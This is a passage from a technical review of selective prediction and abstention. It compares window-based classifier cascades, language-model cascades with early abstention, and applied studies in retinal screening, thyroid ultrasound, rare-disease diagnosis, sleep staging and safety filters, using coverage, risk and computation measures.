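About 20% of inputs go to the second model, so an ensemble of two equal networks takes 1.2 times the computation of one. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the window rule needs 1,200 model runs, while the ordinary cascade needs 1,550 to cover the same window.

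The last step is necessary because the final scores come from two sources. The highest probability in an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, so a second run tends to lower an input's score. The new threshold corrects for the overall shift, but inputs with averaged scores are still ranked together with inputs that kept a single model's score. Xia and Bouganis found that using the same type of score at both stages was enough in their experiments. They would not expect the rule to work if one stage used the maximum softmax probability and the other used a score on a different scale.

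The rule also misses some errors that the full ensemble would catch when the first model is confident. If the first model gives a wrong label 99% and the second gives it 20%, the full ensemble's confidence drops to about 60%, and it would probably reject the input. The cascade never runs the second model, so it accepts the error. An ordinary cascade misses these errors too.

### Ensembles, cascades and larger networks

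Xia and Bouganis used the rule to compare two ways of using extra computation, adding a second network or enlarging the first. They trained EfficientNet at five sizes, B0 to B4, and MobileNet-V2 at five combinations of image resolution and layer width. At each size they trained two networks that differed only in their random seed. They held out 50,000 of ImageNet's training images to set thresholds and tested on its usual validation set. They used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score and averaged each cascade result over both orders of the two networks.

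They measured Cov@5 and the selective risk at 80% coverage (Risk@80), and plotted each against the average number of multiply-accumulate operations per image. The full ensembles were slightly worse than a single larger network at low computation, but could be better at higher computation. The cascades were better than a single scaled-up network at every level of computation, in both families and on both measures. A cascade of two B2 networks had about the same Cov@5 as a single B4 while using less than 30% of the operations. Results at 50% coverage and at 10% risk followed the same pattern.

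Each of these comparisons uses networks from one architecture family, so a better-designed single network might still beat a cascade of older ones. A cascade also saves computation only at inference, since it requires training and storing both networks.

The rule also works inside a single network with intermediate classifiers, where easy inputs can exit early. In three such architectures, MSDNet, GFNet and DVT, windows around three exits gave a better trade-off between coverage at risk and computation than always stopping at the same exit. These exits do not average their outputs, so the gain comes from later exits being better classifiers.

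### The ResNet-50 comparison

The paper's most detailed figures are for ResNet-50, an older, widely used image classifier. They include results for Packed Ensembles, a method that runs several subnetworks in parallel within a single network.

| System | Cov@5 | Risk@80 | Operations (billions) | Images per second, GPU | Milliseconds per image, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 |
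| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 |
| Window cascade | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 |
| Packed Ensemble | 53.7% | 12.7% | 9.29 | 335 | 67.6 |

The ensemble raises Cov@5 by 3.3 points and the cascade raises it by 2.8, about 85% of the ensemble's gain. The ensemble lowers Risk@80 by 1.2 points and the cascade by 1.0. The cascade uses 20% more operations than the single network, while the ensemble uses 100% more.

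On the CPU, the cascade takes a modest 27% longer per image on average than the single network, but the extra time is uneven. Four images in five stop after one network, at about 40 milliseconds, while the rest go on to the ensemble and take about 84. A service that promises a maximum response time therefore has to plan for the ensemble's speed.

The Packed Ensemble does worse than the single network on Cov@5 and better on Risk@80, so their risk-coverage curves cross between 54% and 80% coverage. The Packed Ensemble also uses more than twice the operations. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ResNet-50 has less spare capacity for the subnetworks to use on ImageNet than on smaller-scale data such as CIFAR. The crossing may be chance, because the 0.2-point difference in risk at 80% coverage is 80 errors among 40,000 accepted predictions, out of 50,000 test images, and the table gives no intervals.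 The 0.2-point difference between the cascade and the full ensemble may also be chance. The ensemble's lead over the single network is six times as large, about 480 errors.

The cascade's row must combine results from two cascades, because no single 20-point window gives both. The window around the 5% risk threshold covers roughly the images between 44% and 64% coverage, while the one around 80% coverage runs from 70% to 90%.

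### One cascade or a family of cascades

A cascade with a fixed window matches the ensemble only near its target risk. Xia and Bouganis plotted the whole risk-coverage curve of a cascade aimed at 5% risk. Near 5% risk, its coverage was close to the ensemble's, but further away the curve moved towards the single network's.

At coverage well below the window, nearly every accepted input has stopped after the first model, so its prediction and rank are the same as the single network's. At coverage well above the window, the system also accepts the inputs from the window, which keep any corrections the second model made. The risk there can therefore stay a little below the single network's, although the second model no longer helps decide which inputs to reject.

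AURC averages selective risk over all coverages, so it understates the benefit of such a cascade. Suppose an ensemble lowers risk by one point at every coverage. A fixed cascade that matches the ensemble inside a 20-percentile window and the single network elsewhere lowers AURC by only 0.2 points, even though an operator at the target coverage gets the full one-point reduction in risk.

An evaluator can instead move the window along with the operating point and plot one result from each position. This curve can stay close to the ensemble's throughout, at about 1.2 times the single network's computation, but each point comes from a different cascade, and no single cascade achieves the whole curve. It is the right curve for someone who is choosing between methods and will fix the operating point before deployment. The fixed-window curve shows what happens if the operator later changes the acceptance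 threshold without moving the window.

Suppose a clinic sets up a cascade for 55% coverage and then has to answer 80% of its cases. If it changes only the acceptance threshold, the second network keeps re-examining cases that the system would now accept anyway. Moving the window of scores that sends cases to the second network requires no new training, because the clinic can recompute both thresholds from stored validation outputs. A study that reports an AURC for a cascade therefore has to state whether the window moved as coverage changed.

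### Unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier may receive images that belong to none of its classes, and every such image it accepts is an error. Xia and Bouganis mixed ImageNet images with equal numbers of unfamiliar ones from Openimage-O, which covers many kinds of object, and from a set of iNaturalist plant photographs.

They first tested how well each system separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, whether or not it classified the familiar ones correctly. They measured the share of unfamiliar images each system accepted when it accepted 80% or 95% of familiar ones. Larger single networks did not reliably do better, and on the plant photographs larger EfficientNets were sometimes worse. Adding a second network reliably improved on the single network of the same size, so an ensemble or cascade was the safer way to use extra computation.

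The second test gave equal weight to two kinds of error, accepted misclassifications and accepted unfamiliar images. At thresholds that accepted 50% and 80% of the familiar images, the cascades beat larger single networks at every level of computation. The full ensembles did better than in the earlier comparison, and for EfficientNet they now beat scaling at low computation too.

Unfamiliar images can also slow a cascade down. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images lies among their lowest scores, where many unfamiliar images also fall. In one EfficientNet-B2 cascade, the window contained 15% of the familiar images, because only 5% of them scored below the threshold. About 50% of the mixed images fell in the window, which implies about 85% of the unfamiliar ones. This raised the average computation to about 1.5 times that of one network, compared with 1.15 times on familiar images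 alone.

The equal mixture makes this a severe test. If unfamiliar images made up a tenth of the input, about 22% of all images would go to the second network at the same rates. But an operator seldom knows the share of unfamiliar images in advance, and a system with a fixed computing budget could fall behind when that share rises.

Xia and Bouganis corrected the problem by setting the window's edges at percentiles of the incoming scores, which needs no labels. An operator can run the first network on a whole batch and then choose which inputs to pass on, or keep running statistics of the scores. The share of inputs passed on then stays near its intended level even when the mixture changes. With adjusted windows, the cascades matched or beat larger single networks in every test of separating familiar from unfamiliar images. In the test that counted both kinds of error, the adjustment made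 little difference at 50% coverage, because few unfamiliar images score near such a strict threshold.

### Language models that abstain early

Cascades of language models send each question to a small, cheap model first and pass it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. The price difference between the two can be much greater than between two image classifiers, and refusing a question only after the large model has run costs the most. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, asked whether the small model should be able to refuse a question without passing it to the large one.

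Their rule sets two thresholds, $\xi < \phi$, for each model except the last. The model answers if its confidence is above $\phi$, passes the question to the next model if it is between $\xi$ and $\phi$, and abstains if it is below $\xi$. The last model either answers or abstains. As in the window rule, only questions in the middle group need more computation. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses the same three regions to filter database records, except that a score in the lowest region means a confident "no" and counts as an answer.

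Computation is now a third axis beside risk and coverage. A set of thresholds yields an error rate, a cost and an abstention rate, and one set dominates another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on one. The best achievable combinations form a surface, which is hard to compare by eye. Zellinger and colleagues therefore extended Chow's approach and put a price on each axis:

$$P(\text{accepted error}) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{abstention}).$$

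The first term is the generalized risk. The thresholds were tuned for many combinations of the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_a$, and the results were averaged. The experiments covered 16 pairs of models and six benchmarks, with about 300 questions for tuning and 1,000 for testing on each benchmark.

Compared with cascades in which only the last model could abstain, early abstention lowered the average cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%. The abstention rate rose by 4.1 percentage points, from 18.1% to 22.1% after rounding. The combined loss fell by 2.2%.

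Early abstention lowered cost and reduced errors from 13.7% to 13.0% of all questions, but it also reduced coverage by four points. These averages imply a selective risk of about 16.7% among answered questions in both cases, so the lower overall error rate does not mean that the answers became more reliable. An operator with a fixed coverage requirement would need a comparison at equal coverage, which these averages do not provide.

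Early abstention helped most when the loss penalized computation heavily and abstention lightly. For the Llama models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the pair that differed most in size, cost fell by 21% and the abstention rate rose by 11 percentage points. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, early abstention increased the loss by 2.0%. Perfectly tuned thresholds would rule out an increase, because setting $\xi$ to zero for the small model turns early abstention off. The increase must come from imperfect tuning, and early abstention adds a threshold to tune on the same 300 questions.

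Systems can also stop before the first model has finished its answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) estimates how likely the final answer is to be correct while a language model is still writing out its reasoning. The system abstains once this probability, which serves as the expected reward, falls below a fixed value for abstaining.

### When models find the same questions hard

Early abstention works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. Zellinger and colleagues illustrate the saving with a large model that would abstain on 30% of questions. In their example, the small model's scores identify a fifth of those questions, and the large model would abstain on 80% of the questions the small model flags. The system then stops early on 7.5% of all questions, including some the large model would have answered, which make up 1.5% of all questions. If the small model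 costs a tenth as much as the large one, the total cost falls by 6.75% and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

For a cascade that never abstains, the same correlation is a drawback. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived how much a confidence score improves on passing questions to the second model at random. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two models' accuracies. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC of the first model's score for its own correctness, and $A_2$ the AUROC of that same score for the second model's correctness. Averaged over all shares of questions passed on, the gain in accuracy is

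$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose the models are 70% and 85% accurate and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the score does not predict the second model's errors, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If the score mainly reflects how hard a question is for both models, $A_2$ might be 0.75, and the gain drops to 3.1 points because the second model also gets many of the escalated questions wrong. A system that can abstain should reject those questions at the first stage, so a high $A_2$ makes escalation less useful and early abstention more useful.

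Bouchard tested cascades without abstention on five benchmarks, choosing from eight models and using nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same computing budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points, and in 118 of 135 comparisons it did not help. With simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's correctness, a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The gain did not persist when the scores also reflected difficulty shared across models.

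### Paying for answers that nobody receives

A cascade can cost more than running its large model on everything. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) gives the condition for two stages. If the models cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per question and a share $p$ stops at the first, the average cost is $c_1 + (1-p)\,c_2$. This is less than $c_2$ only if

$$p > \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

When the large model uses 2.7 times as much compute as the small one, more than 37% of questions must stop at the small model for the cascade to use less compute than the large model alone. In that paper, questions stop there only when the small model answers them, but the arithmetic is the same for questions it rejects. Letting the small model abstain therefore makes it easier to exceed 37%.

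Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, studied cascades without this option. Their language models act as judges that try to pick the text people prefer from ten candidates. When a judge is not confident enough, the case goes to a larger one. With a target of 81% agreement with people on accepted cases, a cascade of Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters covered 78% of cases, compared with 64% for the largest model alone. Part of this gain may come from higher risk, because the largest model alone agreed with people on 88% of the cases it accepted, and a cascade could agree less often and still meet the target.

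The remaining 22% of cases went through all three models and received no answer. Including these, the largest model ran on about 43% of all cases, and slightly more than half of its runs ended in rejection. Li and colleagues state that it runs on fewer than 30% of cases, but their figure of 26.5% is its share of answered cases only.

If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, this cascade uses about 84% as much as running the 72-billion-parameter model on every input. It would use about 52% if the smallest model could recognise every input that the cascade eventually rejects. No real score would find them all, but the difference shows how much compute the larger models use on inputs that the cascade then rejects.

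*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) limits the share of all queries on which some stage accepts a wrong answer. This is again a generalized risk, so a system that accepts few answers can meet the limit even if a large share of them are wrong. When every stage rejects a query, a fallback rule still picks one of the models' answers, and errors in those answers do not count towards the limit.

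### Cost, coverage and risk in one experiment

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, reported coverage, selective risk and cost together. They studied which of 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems, 99 of them wrong, a system should release. The system checks an answer by having a language model solve the problem again and seeing whether the results agree.

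Their cascade begins with three attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. If all three agree with the proposed answer, the system releases it, and if none does, the system abstains. If one or two agree, the answer goes to an 8-billion-parameter model, which solves the problem repeatedly until it reaches three agreements or two disagreements. The alternative uses the larger model for every answer and stops at two agreements or three disagreements.

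| | Cascade | Larger model on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Wrong answers released | 7 | 10 |
| Selective risk | 0.39% | 0.54% |
| Tokens generated per answer | 15,744 | 13,427 |
| Tokens weighted by model size | 4,365 | 13,427 |
| Estimated processor time per answer | 14.1 s | 20.3 s |

How much computing the cascade saves depends on the measure. It generates 17% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), but the small model generates most of them. Weighted by model size, the token count is 67% lower. Estimated processor time falls by only 31%, because a model with a fifth of the parameters takes more than a fifth of the time per token. Multiply-accumulate counts for image classifiers can likewise overstate the time saved, so the measured speeds for ResNet-50 are useful.

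The risks differ by only three wrong answers, too few to rank them. The cascade's second stage also requires more agreement, which by itself would lower both risk and coverage. Shared difficulty appears in this study too. Across the 68 two-stage cascades in a wider set of rules, the larger model accepted correct answers 23 percentage points less often on questions the first stage had left undecided than on all questions.

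Lee and colleagues also used a statistical test to choose among 23 rules at several risk limits. The table lists the rules chosen most often when the calibration and test answers came from different models but could concern the same problems. The rule that used the least computation had to cover at least 60% of the calibration answers.

| Risk limit | Rule with the most coverage | Cheapest rule | Cheapest rule: coverage | Cheapest rule: weighted tokens |
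|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Three unanimous 8B attempts | Three unanimous 8B attempts | 71.6% | 16,150 |
| 1.5% | 8B attempts until two agree | Cascade from 1.7B to 8B | 77.7% | 4,107 |
| 2% | 8B attempts until two agree | A 1.7B check that reasons back from the answer | 63.2% | 714 |

The cascade therefore meets the risk limit with the least compute only within a range of limits. A stricter limit requires unanimous agreement among the larger model's attempts, and the small model alone can meet a looser one. Even at the 1.5% limit, when the test problems did not appear in the calibration data, the rule that passed with the least compute was usually three unanimous attempts by the larger model. This used about four times the cascade's weighted compute.

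## Applied studies: medicine, safety filters and other uses

The experiments described so far mostly count every error equally and test on data similar to the data used to set the threshold. Hospitals and online services cannot rely on either assumption. For example, a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary referral, and next year's scans may come from a different machine. Several 2026 studies compare uncertainty scores under such conditions, usually at more than one operating point.

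### Rare diseases and the choice of score

Jiang and colleagues tested systems that suggest a genetic disease from a patient's recorded findings, such as seizures or short stature. They sampled 2,000 patients from 10,374 real cases. Of these, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, one that affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

Eight small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers ranked the correct disease first in 7% to 41% of the less rare cases, but in only 0.7% to 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. At 10% coverage of the ultra-rare cases, even the best of these models cannot exceed 46% selective accuracy, the oracle ceiling for a method that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Large DeepSeek models were right on 16% to 22% of the ultra-rare cases, so the ceiling does not limit them at that coverage.

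The small models' stated confidence could not select the top 10% of cases. Selecting by stated confidence accepted 92% of the cases with Llama-3.1-8B, and 5% of those answers were right. With two Qwen models, it accepted 16% of the cases, and 16% to 18% of those answers were right.

Exomiser, a tool that clinicians already use, ranks genes by how well they match a patient's findings. Its first suggestion was right for 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases. Selecting the tenth of cases with the largest gap between the top two scores raised accuracy to 29.0%, with an interval from 17.7% to 42.7%. Selecting the tenth with the highest top score lowered accuracy to between 0% and 4.3%, depending on how ties were broken, because that tenth fell inside one block of tied cases. Jiang and colleagues also built a tool that compares findings with disease profiles. At 10% coverage, it was 81.0% accurate when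 they selected cases by the gap and 45.8% when they used the top score.

Their explanation is that the score of disease $d$ for patient $x$ has two parts:

$$s(d \mid x) = b(x) + r(d \mid x).$$

The first part of each score, $b(x)$, is the same for every disease but may vary between patients for reasons unrelated to whether the top suggestion is right. Subtracting the second-best score from the best one removes it. To test this, the researchers subtracted an estimate of $b(x)$ from their own tool's scores. Selecting by the corrected top score gave 80.3% accuracy, almost as high as selecting by the gap between the two best scores, but only after they also adjusted a temperature.

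The overall level of the scores, which the gap leaves out, can help with a different decision, whether there is any evidence to find. In SciFact, a system searches 5,183 scientific abstracts for evidence about a claim. The gap predicted whether the top-ranked abstract was relevant better than the top score did, with an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.764. Jiang and colleagues then removed relevant abstracts so that some claims had no evidence, and the gap was the worst of three scores at detecting those claims. When no abstract is relevant, one may still score well above the rest, and only the overall level of the scores shows that it is a poor match.

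*When should we trust the annotation?*, a study of molecule identification, also found that the best score depends on the decision. The system converts a mass spectrum into probabilities for 4,096 structural features, then ranks known molecules by how well they match. Uncertainty about the features was a poor guide to whether the right molecule ranked highly. This makes sense because the right molecule can still rank first when many features are uncertain, if no other candidate matches nearly as well. Uncertainty about the ranking was the best guide overall, and the top candidate's probability was a strong alternative that took much less computation. Uncertainty about the features was more useful when the aim was to predict the features accurately.

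### Winners at different coverages

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, studied seven models that judge whether content is safe. Each model's score is the probability that its first word is the label for "unsafe". The researchers asked each model the question in 15 wordings and averaged the probabilities. They tested the models on UnsafeBench (2,037 images) and HoliSafe-Bench (4,031 image-text pairs).

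Keeping the averaged prediction fixed, they compared three uncertainty scores for deciding which inputs to reject:

- **Spread:** the standard deviation of the 15 probabilities.
- **Entropy:** the entropy of their average. With two classes, this ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum probability, so it is equivalent to the usual baseline.
- **Margin:** how close the probability from one selected wording is to 0.5.

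The table shows on how many of the 14 combinations of model and dataset each score gave the lowest error.

| Measure | Spread | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area from 50% to 100% coverage | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Area from 90% to 100% coverage | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Error at 95% coverage | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Error at 90% coverage | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Entropy leads in every row, but its lead is much smaller at high coverage. Spread had the lowest error at 90% coverage in six combinations and the best area over the wider range in two. So in at least four combinations, a developer who chose a score by the area over the wider range would have picked the wrong one for 90% coverage. The counts don't show the size of each win, so some wins may depend on a few images.

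Errors were more common on images with more spread. With Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the average error rate across wordings was 46% for the tenth of images with the most spread and 17% for the tenth with the least. All 14 combinations showed the same pattern, but entropy usually ranked the errors better. To be justified, a new uncertainty score must therefore beat the baseline as well as correlate with errors.

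Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a clearer conflict between area and operating point. They graded 7,948 test photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, using four grades of severity. Patients with the two higher grades need treatment. Their main measure is the miss rate, which is the share of accepted images showing disease that needs treatment but that the system labels as not needing it.

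They wanted an uncertainty score that responds to doubt about the dangerous grades in particular. They run a network many times with random variation and record the probability $p_k$ of each grade $k$. If its mean is $\mu_k$, their score for that grade is

$$C_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}.$$

Dividing the variance by the mean matters for rare grades. A probability that averages 1% cannot have a variance above about 0.01, so the variance alone would understate disagreement about such a grade. The sum of these scores over all grades approximates the mutual information, a standard measure of how much the runs disagree. Toure and Stephens also built a combined score, CBEC, which is high when the runs shift probability between a grade that needs treatment and one that does not.

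These are their results for a network with dropout, where lower is better in both columns:

| Uncertainty score | Area under the miss-rate curve | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CBEC | 0.197 | 31.6% |
| Entropy | 0.249 | 29.4% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.268 | 34.0% |
| Mutual information | 0.425 | 45.9% |

CBEC had the best area in all 200 bootstrap samples, but entropy had a lower miss rate at 80% coverage. Toure and Stephens explain that a policy can get a good area by doing well at 50% to 70% coverage and still be worse at 80%. A caption in the paper describes CBEC as best at every coverage, which contradicts the result at 80%. Entropy's lead there was 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance because each miss rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even so, a clinic operating at 80% coverage would have no evidence that CBEC's large lead in area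 benefits its patients.

### Which errors the system accepts

The definition of risk can also reverse a comparison at a single coverage. In their main experiment, Toure and Stephens compared ten uncertainty scores on a Bayesian network, which draws its weights at random for each run. At 80% coverage, the maximum softmax probability gave the highest accuracy of the ten (84.6%) but the worst miss rate (43.9%). The larger of the two $C_k$ values for the dangerous grades gave the lowest accuracy (82.7%) but the best miss rate (30.2%).

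This conflict arises because about 70% of the images show no disease, so a score can achieve high overall accuracy by accepting healthy eyes while doing badly on the rest. The Pap smear ensemble described earlier had a similar problem. Its area under the curve was better than the single network's, but it missed more abnormal cells.

The miss rate is computed only over accepted images, so a policy could lower it by sending almost every diseased eye to a doctor. The $C_k$ score's result did not depend on this, since it rejected fewer of the images that needed treatment (27%) than mutual information (33%) or entropy (42%). Of the 1,293 images needing treatment that it accepted, the system still labelled about 390 as not needing it. Even the best of the ten scores was therefore far from safe for unsupervised screening at this coverage.

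The ranking also changed with the method for producing repeated predictions. The larger $C_k$ value had the best area with the Bayesian network but came fifth with dropout. With an ensemble of five networks, CBEC was best, with a miss rate of 23.7% at 80% coverage against 31.4% for $C_k$. Toure and Stephens left entropy out of the ensemble comparison, although it had the lowest miss rate at 80% coverage with dropout, so the experiment cannot show whether a clinic with an ensemble needs the more complicated score.

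### Fixed thresholds on data from elsewhere

Doctors use ultrasound to help decide which thyroid nodules need a needle biopsy. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) describe a system that recommends a biopsy, suggests that none is needed, or sends the image to a radiologist. They developed it on TN5000, a public set of 5,000 images, 71.5% of which show malignant nodules.

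The system averages five networks and decides in two steps. It first rejects images whose uncertainty score is too high. It then rejects those with an intermediate probability of cancer and makes a recommendation for the rest. In each of five rounds of cross-validation, the researchers chose the thresholds on 400 separate images. They required at least 95% of biopsy recommendations to be for cancers and at least 98% of no-biopsy recommendations to be for benign nodules.

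They compared three uncertainty scores for the first step, with a threshold meant to let 80% of images through:

| Uncertainty score | AURC | Sent to a radiologist | Cancers given a no-biopsy suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance | 0.036 | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.031 | 32.3% | 0.14% |

The maximum softmax probability had the best AURC and missed the fewest cancers, but it sent slightly more images to radiologists. The differences in workload are small compared with their uncertainty. Sadib and colleagues kept mutual information as their main score because they set out to study disagreement between networks, and they acknowledge that it was the worst at ranking errors.

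The ensemble was only modestly better than its members, with an AURC of 0.0310 compared with their average of 0.0324. The difference in radiologists' workload could be due to chance. The ensemble suggested no biopsy for about 5 of the 3,574 cancers, compared with about 9 for an average single network. All five networks started from the same pretrained weights, which probably limited the benefit of combining them, as with the fine-tuned copies discussed earlier.

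Sadib and colleagues then trained a final ensemble on TN5000, fixed its thresholds and applied it to TN3K, a test set of 614 images from another source. In the following figures, which come from their counts, an error is a biopsy recommendation for a benign nodule or a no-biopsy suggestion for a cancer.

| Share meant to pass the first step | Test data | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
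| 80% | TN5000 | 68.9% | 4.7% |
| 80% | TN3K | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| 50% | TN3K | 16.3% | 22.0% |

At the 80% setting, the system rejected twice as many of the new images, yet its accepted answers were almost eight times as likely to be wrong. The extra abstentions signalled that the data had changed but did not prevent the risk from rising. All the errors on TN3K were unnecessary biopsy recommendations. The system never suggested skipping a biopsy for a cancer, but it made that suggestion for only six images, so this is weak evidence of safety.

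Part of the increase in risk came from the mix of patients, since only 38.4% of the TN3K images show cancers. On TN5000, the system recommended a biopsy for 80% of cancers and 10% of benign nodules. At those rates, about 83% of its biopsy recommendations on TN3K would have been for cancers, compared with 95% on TN5000. The actual figure was 62%, because the system recommended a biopsy for only 58% of cancers and for 22% of benign nodules. The change in patient mix explains less than half of the drop.

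A stricter limit on disagreement did not give the best protection. The setting meant to let 95% of images through the first step had a stricter probability threshold in the second step than the 50% setting. On TN3K, it accepted 26.1% of images with a selective risk of 21.9%, while the 50% setting accepted only 16.3% at almost the same risk.

The thresholds were unstable even within TN5000. Across the five rounds, the lowest probability of cancer that led to a biopsy recommendation ranged from 0.55 to 0.92. The share of images sent to radiologists ranged from 23% to 39%, so a clinic's workload could differ greatly depending on which round's thresholds it copied.

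Weng and colleagues found the same problem with safety filters. They chose thresholds on UnsafeBench training data so that the filter would flag at most 5% of safe content. With the averaged probability, the filter flagged 6.0% of safe content on the UnsafeBench test set and 17.4% on HoliSafe-Bench. Recalibrating the average on UnsafeBench labels did not change the HoliSafe-Bench figure. The guaranteed thresholds described earlier would not protect against a shift like this.

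Dataset shift also changed whether a single wording or an average of 15 performed better. Weng and colleagues used UnsafeBench labels to select one wording and to recalibrate both it and the average. Measured by log-likelihood, the single wording gave better probabilities for all seven models on the UnsafeBench test set, but the average gave better ones for six of the seven on HoliSafe-Bench. Averaging may therefore be worth making 15 times as many queries when an operator expects unfamiliar data, though this evidence comes from one change of dataset.

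### Counting patients or counting recordings

When each patient contributes many predictions, both axes of the risk-coverage curve depend on whether each patient or each prediction gets equal weight. In *COVER*, Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in sleep staging, which divides a night's brain recording into 30-second segments and assigns each to one of five sleep stages. Their data contain 42,308 segments from 20 people.

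They gave each person equal weight. Suppose person $s$ has $n_s$ segments, of which the system accepts $A_s$ and gets $K_s$ of those wrong. For $S$ people,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \frac{A_s}{n_s}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_s K_s/n_s}{\sum_s A_s/n_s}.$$

For example, suppose one person has 1,800 segments, of which the system accepts 1,200 with 24 errors. A second person has 600 segments, of which it accepts 200 with 20 errors. Pooling all segments gives 58.3% coverage and 3.1% risk. Weighting the two people equally gives 50% coverage and 4.7% risk. The 4.7% is below 6%, the average of their individual risks (2% and 10%), because the system accepts a smaller share of the second person's segments, which gives that person less influence on the risk.

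Equal weighting and pooling gave similar results in this dataset. For the maximum softmax probability, equal weighting gave 31.5% coverage and 3.9% risk, while pooling gave 32.2% and 4.2%. The choice between them would matter more in a hospital where a few long-stay patients supply most of the data.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a second model can improve the choice of which answers to accept. The main classifier uses the raw brain signal and always provides the final labels, while the second model uses hand-designed features. The researchers set each method's threshold to target a risk of at most 5% on data from people not included in training, then tested it on another person.

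| Confidence score | Coverage | Risk | Errors at equal acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 31.5% | 3.9% | 1,467 |
| Weighted combination of both models | 43.6% | 4.3% | 1,031 |
| Learned error score | 48.8% | 4.2% | 867 |
| Learned error score, refined for coverage | 50.4% | 4.5% | 890 |

The weighted combination adapts the asymmetric pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested on photographs. The learned error score uses both models' outputs to predict when the main classifier is wrong. For the last column, every method accepted the same number of segments from each person, 20,639 in total. Selecting segments by the learned error score led to 41% fewer errors than selecting them by the maximum softmax probability, with the same labels.

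The last row shows why coverage at a risk limit can mislead. Song and colleagues trained the refined score to maximise coverage within the 5% limit, and it had the highest coverage. But it also had a higher risk than the unrefined score, and at equal acceptance it made 23 more errors, so its higher coverage did not come from ranking each person's segments better. Its threshold may have used more of the permitted risk. With only 20 people, a 1.6-percentage-point difference in coverage is also weak evidence that the refinement would help new patients.

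### Groups hidden in a pooled curve

A pooled risk-coverage curve can improve while the answers for one group get worse. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 people, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and then accepts only its 500 most confident predictions:

| Group | Risk at full coverage | Accepted predictions | Risk among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10% | 480 of 900 | 2.1% |
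| Minority | 60% | 20 of 100 | 70% |
| Everyone | 15% | 500 of 1,000 | 4.8% |

The overall risk falls by two-thirds, but an accepted answer for a minority patient is more likely to be wrong than before. This can happen when a classifier relies on a pattern that holds for most people. It makes confident errors about people for whom the pattern fails, and a confidence threshold does not remove them.

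In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that abstention tended to widen existing accuracy gaps between groups on five image and text datasets, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-served groups. They also proved, under assumptions about how confidence is distributed, that abstention raises a group's accuracy if it is above 50% at full coverage and lowers it if it is below 50%. When they trained classifiers to have similar full-coverage accuracy across groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group.

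In the retina study, Toure and Stephens's Bayesian network almost never recognised mild disease, the true grade of 587 test images. The oracle ceiling means that no threshold can make its answers on those images accurate. Their miss rate excludes these errors because mild disease does not need treatment, and the errors have little effect on overall accuracy because thousands of other images show healthy eyes.

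A group can also lose out because the system rarely accepts its cases. Jiang and colleagues' sample included 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings. Their tool put the right disease first for 19.4% of these patients, not much less than the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. Yet it accepted none of the 217 and 24.6% of patients with more than 15 findings, because the gap between the top two scores grows as doctors record more findings.

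Patients at a first appointment, or in health systems that record few details, would therefore benefit least from this confidence score. Removing the score's dependence on the number of findings lowered accuracy at 10% coverage from 81.0% to 70.7%. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the fairer score is worth that loss. An evaluator would see this disparity in each group's coverage but not in its selective risk, which is undefined for a group with no accepted cases.

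### Evidence from past cases

Applied studies can measure consequences that most benchmarks leave out, such as a radiologist's workload or the number of cancers that are not biopsied. The studies in this section all used old records rather than testing their systems on patients or users as they arrived, so none shows whether abstention improved care or moderation.

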